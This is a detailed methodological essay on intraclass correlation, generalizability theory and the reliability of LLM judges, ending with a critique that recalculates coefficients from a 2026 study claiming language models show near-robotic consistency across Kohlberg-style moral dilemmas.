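On Level 3, GPT-5's results varied about twice as much from one attempt to the next as GPT-4o's did. Its coefficient is nevertheless twice as high, and Mustahsan and colleagues conclude that it is more consistent as well as more accurate. GPT-4o failed nearly every question on nearly every attempt, so its results were very repeatable, but its coefficient is low because they hardly differed between questions. The coefficient is a better comparison of consistency between agents of equal accuracy. With right-or-wrong marking, accuracy fixes the total variance, so if two agents both score 73%, the one with the higher coefficient repeats itself more.

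The number of attempts also affects the estimate. For GPT-4o on Level 1, the coefficient fell from 0.648 with two attempts per question to 0.561 with 64. Mustahsan and colleagues attribute this to regression to the mean, but a simpler explanation is that their formula uses the variance of the question averages as the variance between questions. That variance includes a part produced by chance differences between attempts, which the usual formula removes with BMS − WMS. If the true value is 0.56, this omission alone would raise the result to about 0.64 with two attempts. Studies of moral dilemmas often have only a few runs. With three runs per dilemma, the same formula would give about 0.25 for a model whose answers varied at random regardless of the dilemma.

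### Answers in the rows and judges in the columns

When the answers are the targets and LLM judges are the raters, the ICC measures how reliable the judges' scores are, which is its traditional use. A high ICC does not show whether the model that wrote the answers reasons similarly across dilemmas.

*Narration-of-Thought* (Cooper and Velásquez, 2026) reports agreement between two models judging ethical reasoning. The study tested a prompt that asks a model to name the people affected by a decision, work out the consequences for them and state what is uncertain before it commits to an action. Two small models from different companies, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-nano, coded features of 3,726 answers to everyday dilemmas. The researchers measured agreement by quadratic-weighted kappa, which corrects for chance and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. With two judges and this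 many answers, this kappa is practically equal to ICC(2,1).

| Feature of the answer | Weighted kappa | Identical codes |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people or groups with a stake | 0.722 | 55.7% |
| Number of hedges or stated unknowns | 0.566 | 41.2% |
| Longest chain of consequences | 0.391 | 34.6% |

Even for the number of parties with a stake, the judges coded more than four in ten answers differently. They agreed much more often (89.1%) on whether an answer committed to an action, though a yes-or-no question leaves less room to disagree. Cooper and Velásquez considered the agreement on chains of consequences too weak and left that feature out of their main claims. When a third judge coded a subset of 177 answers, the pairwise kappas ranged from 0.42 to 0.87.

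Agreement on Kohlberg stages could be better or worse than agreement on these features. The figures may also overstate how well the judges agree, because they pool answers from three prompting styles. The third judge counted 2.7 affected parties on average in one style and 5.1 in another, and large differences between the answers being rated raise the coefficient. Still, the judge is clearly a source of variance that a study with a single judge can't measure.

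That hidden variance can raise or lower a coefficient for cross-dilemma consistency. A judge that assigns unusually high stages to answers on one dilemma increases the differences between dilemmas and lowers ICC(2,1). A judge that scores certain models higher for their style raises their scores equally on every dilemma. This increases the differences between models without making each model's scores less consistent, so the coefficient rises. The second problem appears in one of Cooper and Velásquez's comparisons, where the Claude judge counted on average 0.80 more affected parties than an xAI judge did in the same answers by a Claude model. The gap shrank to 0.46 with a different version of the prompt, and it reversed for answers by xAI's own model.

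LLM judges can also agree with one another and still disagree with human readers. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compared short stories by newer models trained to reason at length with stories by older models from the same companies. A panel of LLM judges preferred the reasoning model's story in 98.3% of 60 pairs, and the bias held across all five judge configurations. Seven human readers gave the reasoning models' stories only 55.2% of their votes and agreed with one another barely more than chance. The judges' preference partly tracked sentence length. If stage judges all favor lofty language, adding more of them won't remove that bias.

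Asking one judge to score the same answers twice is weaker evidence still. In a small pilot reported in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), a judge gave the same scores in both rounds. The coefficient was therefore 1.000, as it would be for any judge that repeated its scores exactly, however bad they were. A technical fault can produce the same result. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) describes a service that stored replies and returned them for identical requests, so that 99.8% of the repeated scores were at first exact copies. The judges looked perfectly consistent until Anand noticed that the replies carried the same identification codes. The same fault could make a model's own answers look perfectly repeatable.

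### Separating the sources in one model

Each of the four layouts examines two factors and holds the others fixed, averages over them or ignores them. Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues began to develop in the 1960s, puts all the factors into one statistical model. Each factor, such as the dilemma or the judge, is a facet. Ten Hove and colleagues distinguish facets of differentiation, whose members the researcher wants to tell apart, from facets of generalization, across which the result should hold. A target's universe score is the average it would get over all acceptable conditions, such as every suitable dilemma and every competent judge. The two-way ICC is the simplest case, with one facet of each type.

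The choice between layouts then becomes a choice of facets. Anand observes that earlier applications of the theory to language models mostly treated the item being scored as the thing to tell apart, which answers a question about the quality of the scoring. He put the AI systems there instead, because he wanted to know whether a benchmark can distinguish one system from another. In the terms of a moral dilemma study, his equation reads:

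score = grand mean + model + dilemma + judge + model × dilemma + model × judge + dilemma × judge + model × dilemma × judge + residual

A product such as model × judge stands for an interaction, here a judge's particular reaction to one model. The residual is the variation that remains when the same judge scores the same answer again. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) uses much the same design, with students, writing tasks and raters in place of models, dilemmas and judges. It estimates seven components, combining the three-way interaction with the residual.

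To include wording and runs, a researcher has every model answer every dilemma under the same set of prompts, several times each. Each term in the enlarged equation has its own variance component. The main ones are:

| Variance component | What a large value would mean |
|---|---|
| Model | Some models get higher stages than others overall |
| Dilemma | Some dilemmas bring out higher stages in every model |
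| Model × dilemma | A dilemma that raises one model's stage lowers another's |
| Wording | Some prompts raise the stage for every model and dilemma |
| Model × wording | Only some models respond to a change of prompt |
| Run | New answers to an unchanged prompt get different stages |
| Judge | Some judges are more lenient than others |
| Model × judge | Some judges favour particular models |
| Dilemma × judge | Some judges give higher stages to particular subjects |

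Two rows of this table, the dilemma component and the model × dilemma component, measure cross-dilemma consistency. Together they show how much a typical model's stage changes between dilemmas once the effects of wording, run and judge are removed. If both are near zero, each model keeps the same stage across dilemmas. This result doesn't depend on whether the models differ from one another, because it isn't divided by the total variance.

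The variance between dilemmas is easy to interpret in the three invented examples. For models A, B and C, it is 1, a standard deviation of one stage, whether the coefficient is 0.50 or 1. For the model that scored 3, 4, 5, 6, 4 and 5, it is 1.1 in both layouts. For the model that always scores 5, it is 0, which describes the model's rigidity well, whereas the coefficient is 0/0 and therefore undefined.

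Researchers can still compute coefficients from the components, and the theory specifies which of them count as error. For ranking models, the error consists of the interactions that involve the model, the variation between runs and the residual. Ten Hove and colleagues call this relative error, and using it gives the consistency form of the coefficient. Absolute error, the kind that matters for cross-dilemma consistency, also includes the dilemma, wording and judge components and the interactions among them. Using it gives the agreement form.

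Statistical analysis cannot separate the effects of factors that the study did not vary. If there is only one judge, its tendency to give higher scores to answers about life and death cannot be distinguished from a real effect of the dilemma. Chance variation between answers can likewise be mistaken for a model's particular reaction to a dilemma if there is only one run. A design with ten models, six dilemmas, three wordings, three runs and three judges can separate these effects, but it requires 540 answers and 1,620 scores.

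### How many dilemmas, and how many judges

Ten Hove and colleagues describe two steps in such an analysis. A generalizability study estimates the components, and a decision study then uses them to work out how many dilemmas, runs or judges a later test would need. Averaging over more dilemmas shrinks the components that involve dilemmas, but it does nothing to the model × judge component, which shrinks only with more judges. With a single judge and relative error, the coefficient therefore cannot rise above

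model variance / (model variance + model × judge variance)

however many dilemmas the researchers add.

Anand measured this ceiling with 350,000 scores of answers to general chatbot questions. On MT-Bench, a widely used set of open-ended questions, it was 0.600 with a panel of nine judges. He had included three of the nine to test how judges differ, among them a deliberately weak model and an outdated one. With only the six current models, the ceiling was 0.798, and a test with 30 questions needed five judges to reach 0.80. The ceiling therefore depends on the judges as well as the questions. The scoring method mattered even more. When judges chose the better of two answers, the ceiling rose to 0.986, although a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. Stage scoring resembles the weaker method, because the judge assigns a number to one answer at a time. Only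 a study of stage scores can settle whether judges of moral stages favour particular models as much as judges of chatbot answers do.

*CyclicJudge* (2026) also breaks score variation down by source, and its results suggest that the balance depends heavily on the material. On MT-Bench, the question was the largest source of variation in an individual score. On MindEval, a set of simulated therapy sessions, differences between judges were ten times as large as those between scenarios or between repeated generations. The scenarios all used the same rubrics, so they varied much less in difficulty, and each generation was a ten-turn session, so much of the randomness averaged out. Moral dilemmas scored on a single six-stage rubric may well resemble MindEval more than MT-Bench, in which case the choice of judge would affect scores more than the choice of dilemma.

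Prompt wording can interact strongly with the model even when its average effect is zero. If a philosopher prompt raises half the models by one stage and lowers the other half by one stage, the overall average doesn't change. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) therefore measures the influence of prompts using all the variance components that involve them, including their interaction with the model. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* also treats the wording of the judge's rubric as a separate facet, because each study normally uses one wording and inherits any bias it has. In 200 simulated studies with three wordings and 210 answers, the estimates were right on average, but the 5th and 95th percentiles of the absolute-agreement coefficient were 0.667 and 0.988. A single study with three wordings could therefore easily make a rubric look much more or much less dependable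 than it is.

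## Reading the value: thresholds, sampling error and spread

Papers that report an ICC often attach a label such as "good" or "excellent", usually from one of two scales. Cicchetti (1994), in *Guidelines, Criteria, and Rules of Thumb for Evaluating Normed and Standardized Assessment*, proposed one for psychological tests. Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, proposed a stricter one for clinical measurements.

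| ICC | Label on the 1994 scale | Label on the 2016 scale |
|---|---|---|
| Under 0.40 | Poor | Poor |
| 0.40–0.49 | Fair | Poor |
| 0.50–0.59 | Fair | Moderate |
| 0.60–0.74 | Good | Moderate |
| 0.75–0.90 | Excellent | Good |
| Over 0.90 | Excellent | Excellent |

A coefficient of 0.65 is good on the older scale but moderate on the newer one, and 0.80 drops from excellent to good. The two scales give the same label only below 0.40 and above 0.90.

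### The grounds for the cut-offs

Cicchetti wrote his 1994 article for clinicians choosing a test of, say, intelligence or everyday skills for a particular patient. He offered "simple rules of thumb", which he said drew on his experience developing and evaluating tests. Cicchetti (2017), in *Choice of Agreement Statistics*, restates the cut-offs, applies them to ICC(2,1) and traces them to the 1994 article and an earlier one from 1981.

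Koo and Li say there are no standard values for acceptable reliability. They cite a textbook for their cut-offs, which they intend for studies that have, whenever possible, at least 30 targets that differ from one another and at least three raters. The cut-offs were not meant for a coefficient of 0.80 from ten similar targets.

Other researchers sometimes confuse the two scales. *SUST Bangla Emotional Speech Corpus (SUBESCO)* lists the 1994 cut-offs but credits them to Koo and Li. It describes a single-score coefficient of 0.751 as good, which is correct on Koo and Li's actual scale but should be excellent on the cut-offs it lists. *Reliability of Diagnosis and Clinical Efficacy of Cranial Osteopathy*, a review of a manual therapy, credits "excellent" above 0.75 to Fleiss. The reviewers accepted only excellent reliability. They granted that this might be a very high bar for manual therapy,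 but thought it necessary because the theory behind cranial osteopathy is disputed. That is a better reason for a threshold than a table of labels, because it depends on what the scores are for.

### What the labels grade

Both scales grade measuring instruments. *Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity physical function* uses Koo and Li's scale as they intended, to judge whether measurements of arm function are reliable enough to build into robotic devices that assess stroke patients. If two measurements of the same patient under the same conditions differ, at least one of them is wrong, so a higher coefficient is better.

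This reasoning does not hold when the columns are dilemmas, because a person who reasons at different stages about Heinz's theft and a broken promise has not necessarily made a mistake. A coefficient of 0.95 would be "excellent" only in that a single dilemma is enough to estimate a model's usual stage.

Neither Cicchetti's scale nor Koo and Li's sets a threshold for moral answers across dilemmas, so neither gives a reason to treat 0.90 as the point where consistent answers become rigid. To set such a threshold, researchers would need coefficients from respondents known from other evidence to adapt their reasoning to each case, and from respondents known not to.

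### The interval around the coefficient

A coefficient is an estimate from a limited number of targets and raters, and a 95% confidence interval shows how far off it might be. If a study were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true value. Shrout and Fleiss reviewed the methods for calculating these intervals for each form of the ICC.

The calculation is short for the consistency form. In their table of six targets and four judges, the ratio BMS/EMS is 11.03. Statistical tables of the F distribution supply two factors for a table of this size, 3.58 and 6.43. Dividing the ratio by the first gives 3.08, and multiplying it by the second gives 70.9. Each result then goes into the formula

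(F − 1) / (F + *k* − 1)

which yields 0.34 and 0.95. The estimate of 0.71 could therefore be far too high or far too low. ICC(2,1) needs a longer formula, because the variance between judges is itself an estimate from only four people. Its value was 0.29, and the interval runs from 0.02 to 0.76, or from poor to excellent on Cicchetti's scale.

Koo and Li advise readers to apply labels such as "good" and "excellent" to the confidence interval instead of the estimate. In their example, three raters score 30 targets and ICC(2,1) is 0.932, with an interval from 0.879 to 0.965. They call this reliability "good" to "excellent" because the interval spans both labels, although the estimate alone would be "excellent". An interval from 0.92 to 0.99 would justify "excellent" alone.

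Kasat and colleagues tested 13 models, fewer than half the number of targets Koo and Li recommend. The next table gives the intervals for 13 models and six dilemmas, and for two larger designs. They are calculated with the short formula, which assumes that no dilemma brings out higher stages than another.

| Models | Dilemmas | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.38–0.82 |
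| 13 | 6 | 0.90 | 0.80–0.96 |
| 13 | 6 | 0.95 | 0.90–0.98 |
| 13 | 60 | 0.90 | 0.82–0.96 |
| 30 | 6 | 0.90 | 0.84–0.94 |

With 13 models and six dilemmas, an estimate of 0.90 is good evidence that the true value is not 0.60, but it is too imprecise to distinguish 0.85 from 0.95. The estimate must be slightly above 0.95 for the whole interval to lie above 0.90. Adding models narrows the interval faster than adding dilemmas. Even ten times as many dilemmas would hardly help, because most of the uncertainty is about how much models in general differ from one another, and 13 models give only a rough idea of that.

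If the dilemmas differ in level, the interval for ICC(2,1) is wider. For example, if the estimate is 0.90 and half of the error variance comes from differences between dilemmas, the interval runs from 0.76 to 0.97. More dilemmas would narrow the interval, since six stories are a small sample of the moral problems a researcher might have used.

*Measuring how motivation affects information quality assessment* shows that having many raters does little to make an ICC estimate more precise when there are few targets. In one group, 265 people rated the accuracy of the same six items, and ICC(2,1) was 0.31. The mean squares in the paper give an interval from 0.14 to 0.73, despite the 1,590 ratings. The coefficient for the average of all 265 people is 0.99, so on either scale the same ratings count as poor for a single rater and excellent for the average.

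A separate coefficient for each model would be based on even less data. With three prompts as rows and six dilemmas as columns, an estimate of 0.90 has an interval from 0.60 to almost 1.

All these intervals assume that the scores follow a bell curve and that the targets are a random sample. But stage scores are whole numbers from 1 to 6, and models from one developer may well resemble one another because they share training data and methods. The intervals are therefore probably too narrow.

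### Restricted spread

Even an exact coefficient can be misleading if the targets are too similar. Suppose two groups of models each have a residual variance of 0.20 and the dilemmas do not differ in level. In both groups, a typical score then lies about 0.45 of a stage from the model's own average. If the target variance is 0.05 in the first group, the coefficient is 0.05/0.25, or 0.20. If it is 1.80 in the second, the coefficient is 1.80/2.00, or 0.90. The second coefficient is higher only because the models in that group differ more from one another, and they are no steadier than those in the first.

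Restricted spread is the problem of targets varying so little that the coefficient is low or undefined even though the raters' scores hardly differ. In a small example from Cicchetti, two clinicians score five people on a test where ordinary scores run from 86 to 111. They give identical scores to four people and differ by one point on the fifth, yet ICC(2,1) is only 0.60 because every score is either 104 or 105. In another of his examples, the second set of ten scores is always exactly one point below the first, but the coefficient is 0.95 because the people range over ten points.

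The next table applies this to 13 models and six dilemmas, or 78 scores. Each model stays at a single stage across all six dilemmas, except that two models each have one score that is one stage away from their usual stage. These two scores are on different dilemmas. Only the models' usual stages change from row to row.

| Usual stages | ICC(2,1) | Standard deviation within models | Identical pairs within models |
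|---|---|---|---|
| Six models at 5, seven at 6 | 0.90 | 0.16 | 95% |
| One model at 5, twelve at 6 | 0.74 | 0.16 | 95% |
| All 13 models at 6 | −0.02 | 0.16 | 95% |

The last column gives the share of all pairs of scores from the same model that are equal. The models are equally steady in all three rows by either of the last two columns, but the coefficient falls from 0.90 to slightly below zero.

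The link between spread and coefficient also gives readers a way to check a published value. Rearranging the definition of ICC(2,1) gives

error variance = target variance × (1 − ICC) / ICC

where the error includes differences between dilemmas. At 0.90, the error variance is one ninth of the target variance. If the models' true average stages have a standard deviation of 0.3, the error can have a standard deviation of only 0.1. With whole-number scores, that allows roughly one score in a hundred to lie a stage away from the model's usual one. Anyone who knows how far apart the average stages of Kasat and colleagues' models are can work out how steady those models must have been to reach 0.90.

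### Ceilings and six-step scores

The spread of scores must be narrow when most models score near the top of Kohlberg's scale. If every score is a 5 or a 6, the total variance can hardly exceed 0.25, and it reaches that only when the two stages are about equally common. At a variance of 0.25, a coefficient of 0.90 allows about one stray score in 40, as in the first row of the last table.

A ceiling can also raise the coefficient. A model whose reasoning is more sophisticated about the Heinz dilemma than about a promise may still get 6, the highest score, for both. The ceiling hides that variation, so it no longer counts as error. If other models score well below 6, the spread between models remains large, and the coefficient rises. Whether a ceiling has lowered or raised a particular coefficient depends on the distribution of scores, so a paper should report how many answers received each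 score.

The ICC also treats the steps between stages as equal. Cicchetti cites simulations he published with two colleagues in 1985 as evidence that researchers can do this for scales with seven or more categories. Kohlberg's scheme has fewer than seven. Adding a category would not settle whether its steps can be treated as equal, because the simulations concerned scales with an underlying quantity, such as the severity of a symptom, and moral stages may not have one.

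Weighted kappa, a common alternative for ordered categories, does not avoid the problem, because the researcher still has to decide how much worse a two-stage difference is than a one-stage difference. Cicchetti and Fleiss, in *Comparison of the Null Distributions of Weighted Kappa*, found by simulation that the minimum sample is between 20 and 100 cases, depending on the number of categories. A comparison of two dilemmas across 13 models has only 13 cases, which is below even the lowest minimum.

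The assumption that stages are equally spaced can easily be tested by recalculating the ICC with different distances between them, for example by counting the step from 5 to 6 as half a step. If the coefficient barely changes, the assumption has little effect. It has no effect when all the scores are 5s and 6s, because only one step is in use.

### Five rounds of scoring clinical summaries

A coefficient can also be high even when many individual scores change. Stadler, Bucichowski and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Retest Reliability of Large Language Models and Their Concordance With Human Experts*, had four language models score 122 short case summaries by medical students. The rubric had six items, two scored 0 or 1 and four scored 0, 1 or 2. Each model scored every summary five times under each of four prompts, with the randomness setting at zero.

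The ICC was at least 0.88 for every combination of model and prompt. Fleiss' kappa, which counts only exact matches and subtracts those expected by chance, ranged from 0.32 to 1.00. But the published ICC is the one-way form for the average of five runs. The third column below shows the ICC for a single run, calculated with the Spearman–Brown formula.

| Model and prompt | ICC, average of five runs | ICC, single run | Fleiss' kappa |
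|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, instructions only | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.32 |
| Mistral 7B, examples and step-by-step reasoning | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4o, instructions only | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Mistral Large, step-by-step reasoning | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, instructions only | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Averaging accounts for about half of the gap in the first row and all of it in the fourth. Most of the rest probably arises because kappa counts every mismatch as complete disagreement, while the ICC gives less weight to a one-point difference than to a two-point one.

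A systematic bias cannot explain the gap between a high ICC and a lower kappa, because both coefficients compare a model only with itself and a constant bias changes neither. Stadler and colleagues suggest that the gap does point to such a bias, perhaps because a model anchors its scale differently from the human experts.

They are more convincing when they warn that the steps of their rubric may not be equal and make kappa their main measure of repeatability. Their results also show that repeatability is weak evidence of accuracy. With instructions only, Claude scored every summary the same way all five times, but its scores matched the experts' only 59% of the time.

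### Agreement of 98% and a kappa of zero

An agreement coefficient can be low even when raters almost always agree, if nearly every score is the same. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, a study of how rewording affects moral verdicts, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) had a language model rewrite everyday dilemmas from Reddit. Two people then checked 100 of the rewritten texts. One question was whether the rewrite had changed the feature it was meant to change. The raters gave the same answer for 98 texts, but kappa was 0.00.

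The arithmetic is simple. The first rater said yes to all 100 texts and the second to 98. Two raters who answered at random at those rates would agree on 98% of texts (1.00 × 0.98). Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most there could be:

(0.98 − 0.98) / (1 − 0.98) = 0

ICC(2,1) for the same answers is also 0. If the first rater had said no to one of the two texts that the second rater rejected, agreement would have risen to 99% and kappa to 0.66. That change to one answer in 200 would have moved kappa from the bottom of Cicchetti's scale to "good".

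Van Nuenen and Sachdeva attribute their low values to the kappa paradox, in which kappa is low despite high agreement when almost all the answers fall into one category. They are right about this question, but the explanation works less well for whether the rewrite had introduced unintended changes. There the raters agreed on 75% of texts, and kappa was −0.04. The first rater found unintended changes in 19 texts and the second in 8. They disagreed on 25 texts, so they can have found changes in only one text in common, and most of their agreement was on texts where neither saw a problem.

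Readers still need to look at the counts when a study uses another coefficient. Stadler and colleagues used Gwet's AC1 for the yes-or-no items when they compared models with experts, because it is less sensitive to lopsided answers. For the question with 98% agreement, AC1 would be 0.98, which seems fair. For the unintended changes it would be 0.67, which looks respectable even though the two raters picked out only one text in common.

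### What to report beside the coefficient

*Evaluating implementation of the Transparency and Openness Promotion (TOP) guidelines* sets out a plan for rating scientific journals' policies that includes reporting both reliability and agreement, because either can be high when the other is low. Reporting both also suits studies of moral dilemmas. Koo and Li ask researchers to report the coefficient's exact form, the software used and the 95% confidence interval along with its value. A study of consistency across dilemmas should also report the variance components, the standard deviation within respondents and the share of identical scores.

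For a claim about rigidity, the standard deviation within respondents is more informative than the ICC. It is the square root of the sum of the dilemma and residual variances, and it measures, in stages, how far a typical score lies from the respondent's own average. Two of the invented groups above have an ICC of 0.90, but the standard deviation within respondents is 0.45 of a stage in one and 0.16 in the other.

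The share of identical scores is the easiest of these figures to understand, but it can be high by chance. If 90% of all answers score 5 and the rest score 6, two answers picked at random match 82% of the time. An observed share of 85% would be weak evidence that each model has a stage of its own. It could still be evidence that the models give nearly every dilemma the same stage, if the judge can distinguish the stages.

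## The 2026 study that reported coefficients above 0.90

In March 2026, Kasat and colleagues released a study claiming that language models answer moral dilemmas with "near-robotic" consistency. They report an ICC above 0.90 for each of 13 models. Their tables show that average stage scores change little from one dilemma to the next. But the same tables rule out a single-score coefficient above 0.90 for at least seven of the models, whether the rows are prompts or dilemmas.

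### Thirteen models, six dilemmas and three prompts

The models ranged from Ministral 8B, with 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), to two DeepSeek models with 671 billion, and included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o. Each model answered six dilemmas: Heinz and the drug, the trolley problem (whether to divert a runaway tram so that it kills one person instead of several), a lifeboat dilemma, a doctor deciding whether to tell a patient the truth, a theft of food, and a broken promise. The researchers chose them to cover harm, fairness, property, authority and loyalty. They posed each dilemma in three ways, as a plain question, with an instruction to reason step by step, and with an instruction to answer as a moral philosopher.

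The researchers collected three responses for every combination of model, dilemma and prompt. A complete set would contain 702 responses, and they give the total as more than 600. Their analysis of model size and training, however, uses 234 scores, one per combination. They don't explain how three responses became one score, but they seem not to have averaged them. Each of the 13 models' average stages is a whole number of eighteenths (5.28, for example, is 5 and 5/18), as one would expect if each model had 18 whole-number scores. Averaging the three responses would have put many of these figures between eighteenths.

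Kasat and colleagues presented the work at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, apparently in a workshop on contradictions between related answers. The conference listing contains the abstract but no reviews. The paper has no link to code or the scored responses, so outsiders can check the coefficients only against its published tables and figures.

### High stages everywhere

The researchers compared the models' stages with approximate percentages for human adults.

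| Stage | Model responses | Human adults |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 5% |
| 2 | 1% | 10% |
| 3 | 3% | 15% |
| 4 | 10% | 50% |
| 5 | 55% | 15% |
| 6 | 31% | 5% |

Stages 5 and 6 account for 86% of the models' responses but about 20% of the human ones. Kasat and colleagues cite the Moral Machine experiment, an online survey about whom a self-driving car should spare, as a source for the human figure. Participants gave verdicts, which do not reveal a Kohlberg stage.

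The average stage differed little between dilemmas.

| Dilemma | Average stage |
|---|---|
| Trolley problem | 5.61 |
| Heinz and the drug | 5.54 |
| Lifeboat | 5.47 |
| Broken promise | 5.40 |
| Doctor and the truth | 5.32 |
| Stolen food | 5.28 |

The gap between the highest and lowest average is 0.33 of a stage. The gap between prompts is slightly larger, at 0.41, with averages of 5.20 for the plain question, 5.48 with step-by-step reasoning and 5.61 in the role of a moral philosopher. The researchers tested the three prompts, found p = 0.15 and concluded that prompting has no significant effect on the stage and that high-stage reasoning is "baked in". But a non-significant result does not show that prompting has no effect.

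Larger models tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of 0.52 between size and average stage, but the effect was small in practice. Differences between three size groups explained 5% of the variance in stage scores, and model averages ranged only from 5.00 for Qwen3-32B to 6.00 for Qwen3-235B.

### The case for moral ventriloquism

Kasat and colleagues reasoned that if models developed moral reasoning as people do, their stages would rise with model size, change with the prompt and the dilemma, and come to resemble the human distribution. They found little of this. To explain their results, they propose *moral ventriloquism*, the hypothesis that models have picked up the language of mature moral reasoning without going through the development it normally reflects.

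The suspected cause is alignment training, in which developers reward answers that human raters, or models standing in for them, judge to be ethically appropriate. Answers that mention rights, universal principles and the avoidance of harm are likely to be rewarded, so a model could learn to use that vocabulary for any moral dilemma. The main evidence that models do this is the high ICC, which the researchers take to mean that a model's stage does not depend on the dilemma.

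They also report *moral decoupling*, in which a model gives a Stage 5 or 6 justification for an action they associate with Stage 3 or 4. The gap between justification and action was largest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and smallest in DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-235B, two models trained to reason at length. For most models, the stated reasoning broadly matched the action.

People at the same stage can reach opposite verdicts, so decoupling isn't strong evidence of incoherence. In one figure, the researchers treat breaking a rule as the principled choice that should accompany Stages 5 and 6. But a doctor who tells a patient the truth out of respect for the patient's right to decide is coherently following a rule for a Stage 5 reason.

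The researchers regard the models' high-stage language as an established finding, but the lack of underlying reasoning as a hypothesis that would need evidence from inside the models. They acknowledge that their data cannot show that alignment training caused the pattern. They also concede that the high scores may follow from the choice of scale, because Kohlberg's highest stages closely resemble what developers train models to say.

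As a partial control, the researchers point to Qwen3-30B Coder, a model tuned for programming. They say it received less moral training than comparable general-purpose models, used a sparser moral vocabulary and had a lower average stage. The table of averages does not clearly support the claim about stage. The coding model averaged 5.33, while Qwen3-32B, a general-purpose model of nearly the same size from the same developer, averaged 5.00. They also say the two models trained to reason at length had the highest stage scores. That is true of Qwen3-235B, but DeepSeek R1 averaged 5.33, slightly below the mean for all 13 models.

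### Whether the judges explain the result

Kasat and colleagues respond to the concern that their judges reward rhetoric by arguing that a uniform inflation of scores cannot explain the high ICC. That is correct unless scores reach the top of the scale. A judge that raises both a Stage 4 answer and a Stage 5 answer to 6 erases a real difference between dilemmas.

Their next argument is that three judges from different developers agreed closely.

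| Judge | Average stage | Standard deviation | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 5.42 | 0.31 | 0.85 |
| Claude Sonnet | 5.47 | 0.28 | 0.87 |
| Llama-3 | 5.35 | 0.34 | 0.82 |

These figures show that the judges were about equally lenient overall, but not that they gave the same stage to the same answer. Suppose one judge gives a 6 to 42% of answers and a 5 to the rest, and another independently gives a 6 to 47% and a 5 to the rest. Their averages would be 5.42 and 5.47, as in the table, but they would agree on only about half of the answers. A coefficient with answers in the rows and judges in the columns would measure this agreement, but the paper does not include one.

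The standard deviations can't refer to single answers either. Whole-number scores that average 5.42 must have a standard deviation of at least 0.49, which occurs when every score is a 5 or a 6. The smaller figures in the table probably describe the spread of averages, such as one per model, and averaging hides disagreement about individual answers.

The judges' confidence averaged 0.87 for answers at Stages 5 and 6 and 0.71 for the rare answers at Stages 3 and 4. The researchers take some reassurance from this and conclude that the scoring is most reliable at the stages where most answers fall. But confidence would also be high at Stages 5 and 6 if the judges were responding to lofty language in the answers.

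An inflated stage score would widen the measured gap between a response's justification and its action, so a judge that scored a Stage 4 justification as Stage 6 could create decoupling where the original answer was coherent. This weakens the study's remaining argument, which is that inflation should affect decoupling less because decoupling involves a comparison within a single response.

### An unclear coefficient

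Kasat and colleagues describe their coefficients inconsistently. The main text has one coefficient per model, the appendix has ICC(3,1) for the whole group, and a caption for a chart of the individual models refers to ICC(2,1).

According to the study's appendix, a value above 0.90 means that dilemmas account for a negligible part of the variance. This interpretation depends on the form of the coefficient. ICC(3,1) cannot support it, because that form leaves out differences between the dilemmas' averages.

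The captions are also hard to reconcile. According to one, every model exceeds 0.90. In another, the researchers describe DeepSeek V3.1's coefficient as "notably low" and Ministral 8B's as nearly perfect. The captions could both be right if "notably low" means a value such as 0.91 beside others close to 1, but the researchers print no exact figures. The coefficient is undefined for Qwen3-235B, which received a 6 every time, and Qwen3-32B, which received a 5 every time.

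The paper also reports the scores inconsistently. The main text puts 10% of responses at Stage 4 and 4% below it. But a heatmap of stages by model shows Stage 4 for only two models, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout, at about 11% each, and nothing lower. In the heatmap, about 98% of scores are at Stages 5 and 6, compared with 86% in the main text. If the researchers kept only the most common score from each set of three responses, some rare Stage 4 scores would disappear from the heatmap, but that would not easily explain why the share at Stage 6 rises from 31% to 40%.

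The study also reports an average entropy of 1.82 bits. Entropy measures how evenly a model's answers spread over the stages, and three stages can produce at most 1.58 bits. An average of 1.82 therefore requires regular use of at least four stages, but no model in the heatmap has more than three. The researchers cite this high entropy as a sign of instability, which is odd given the near-robotic consistency they report.

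### Recalculating with models in the rows

The coefficients in the rest of this section are not in the paper. They come from arithmetic on its published tables.

The layout in the appendix has 13 models in the rows and six dilemmas in the columns, and each cell can hold a model's average over the three prompts. The variance of the 13 model averages is 0.0675, and the variance of the six dilemma averages is 0.0163. Multiplying the first by the number of dilemmas and the second by the number of models gives the mean squares:

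- BMS = 6 × 0.0675 = 0.405
- JMS = 13 × 0.0163 = 0.212

The residual mean square, EMS, requires the individual cells, but the most favourable case for a high coefficient is a residual of zero. The formula then reduces to

ICC(2,1) = 0.0675 / (0.0675 + 0.0163) = 0.81

Any residual would make the numerator smaller and the denominator larger. With these averages, ICC(2,1) therefore cannot exceed about 0.81.

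This ceiling comes from differences between the dilemmas, so it does not apply to ICC(3,1). The dilemma averages alone would allow ICC(3,1) to reach 1, but only if all 13 models' averages rose and fell in parallel from dilemma to dilemma. Whole-number scoring makes that impossible. Qwen3-235B and Qwen3-32B have the same average on every dilemma, while Ministral 8B's average has to vary because its scores are three 6s and fifteen 5s, and three 6s cannot be divided equally among six dilemmas.

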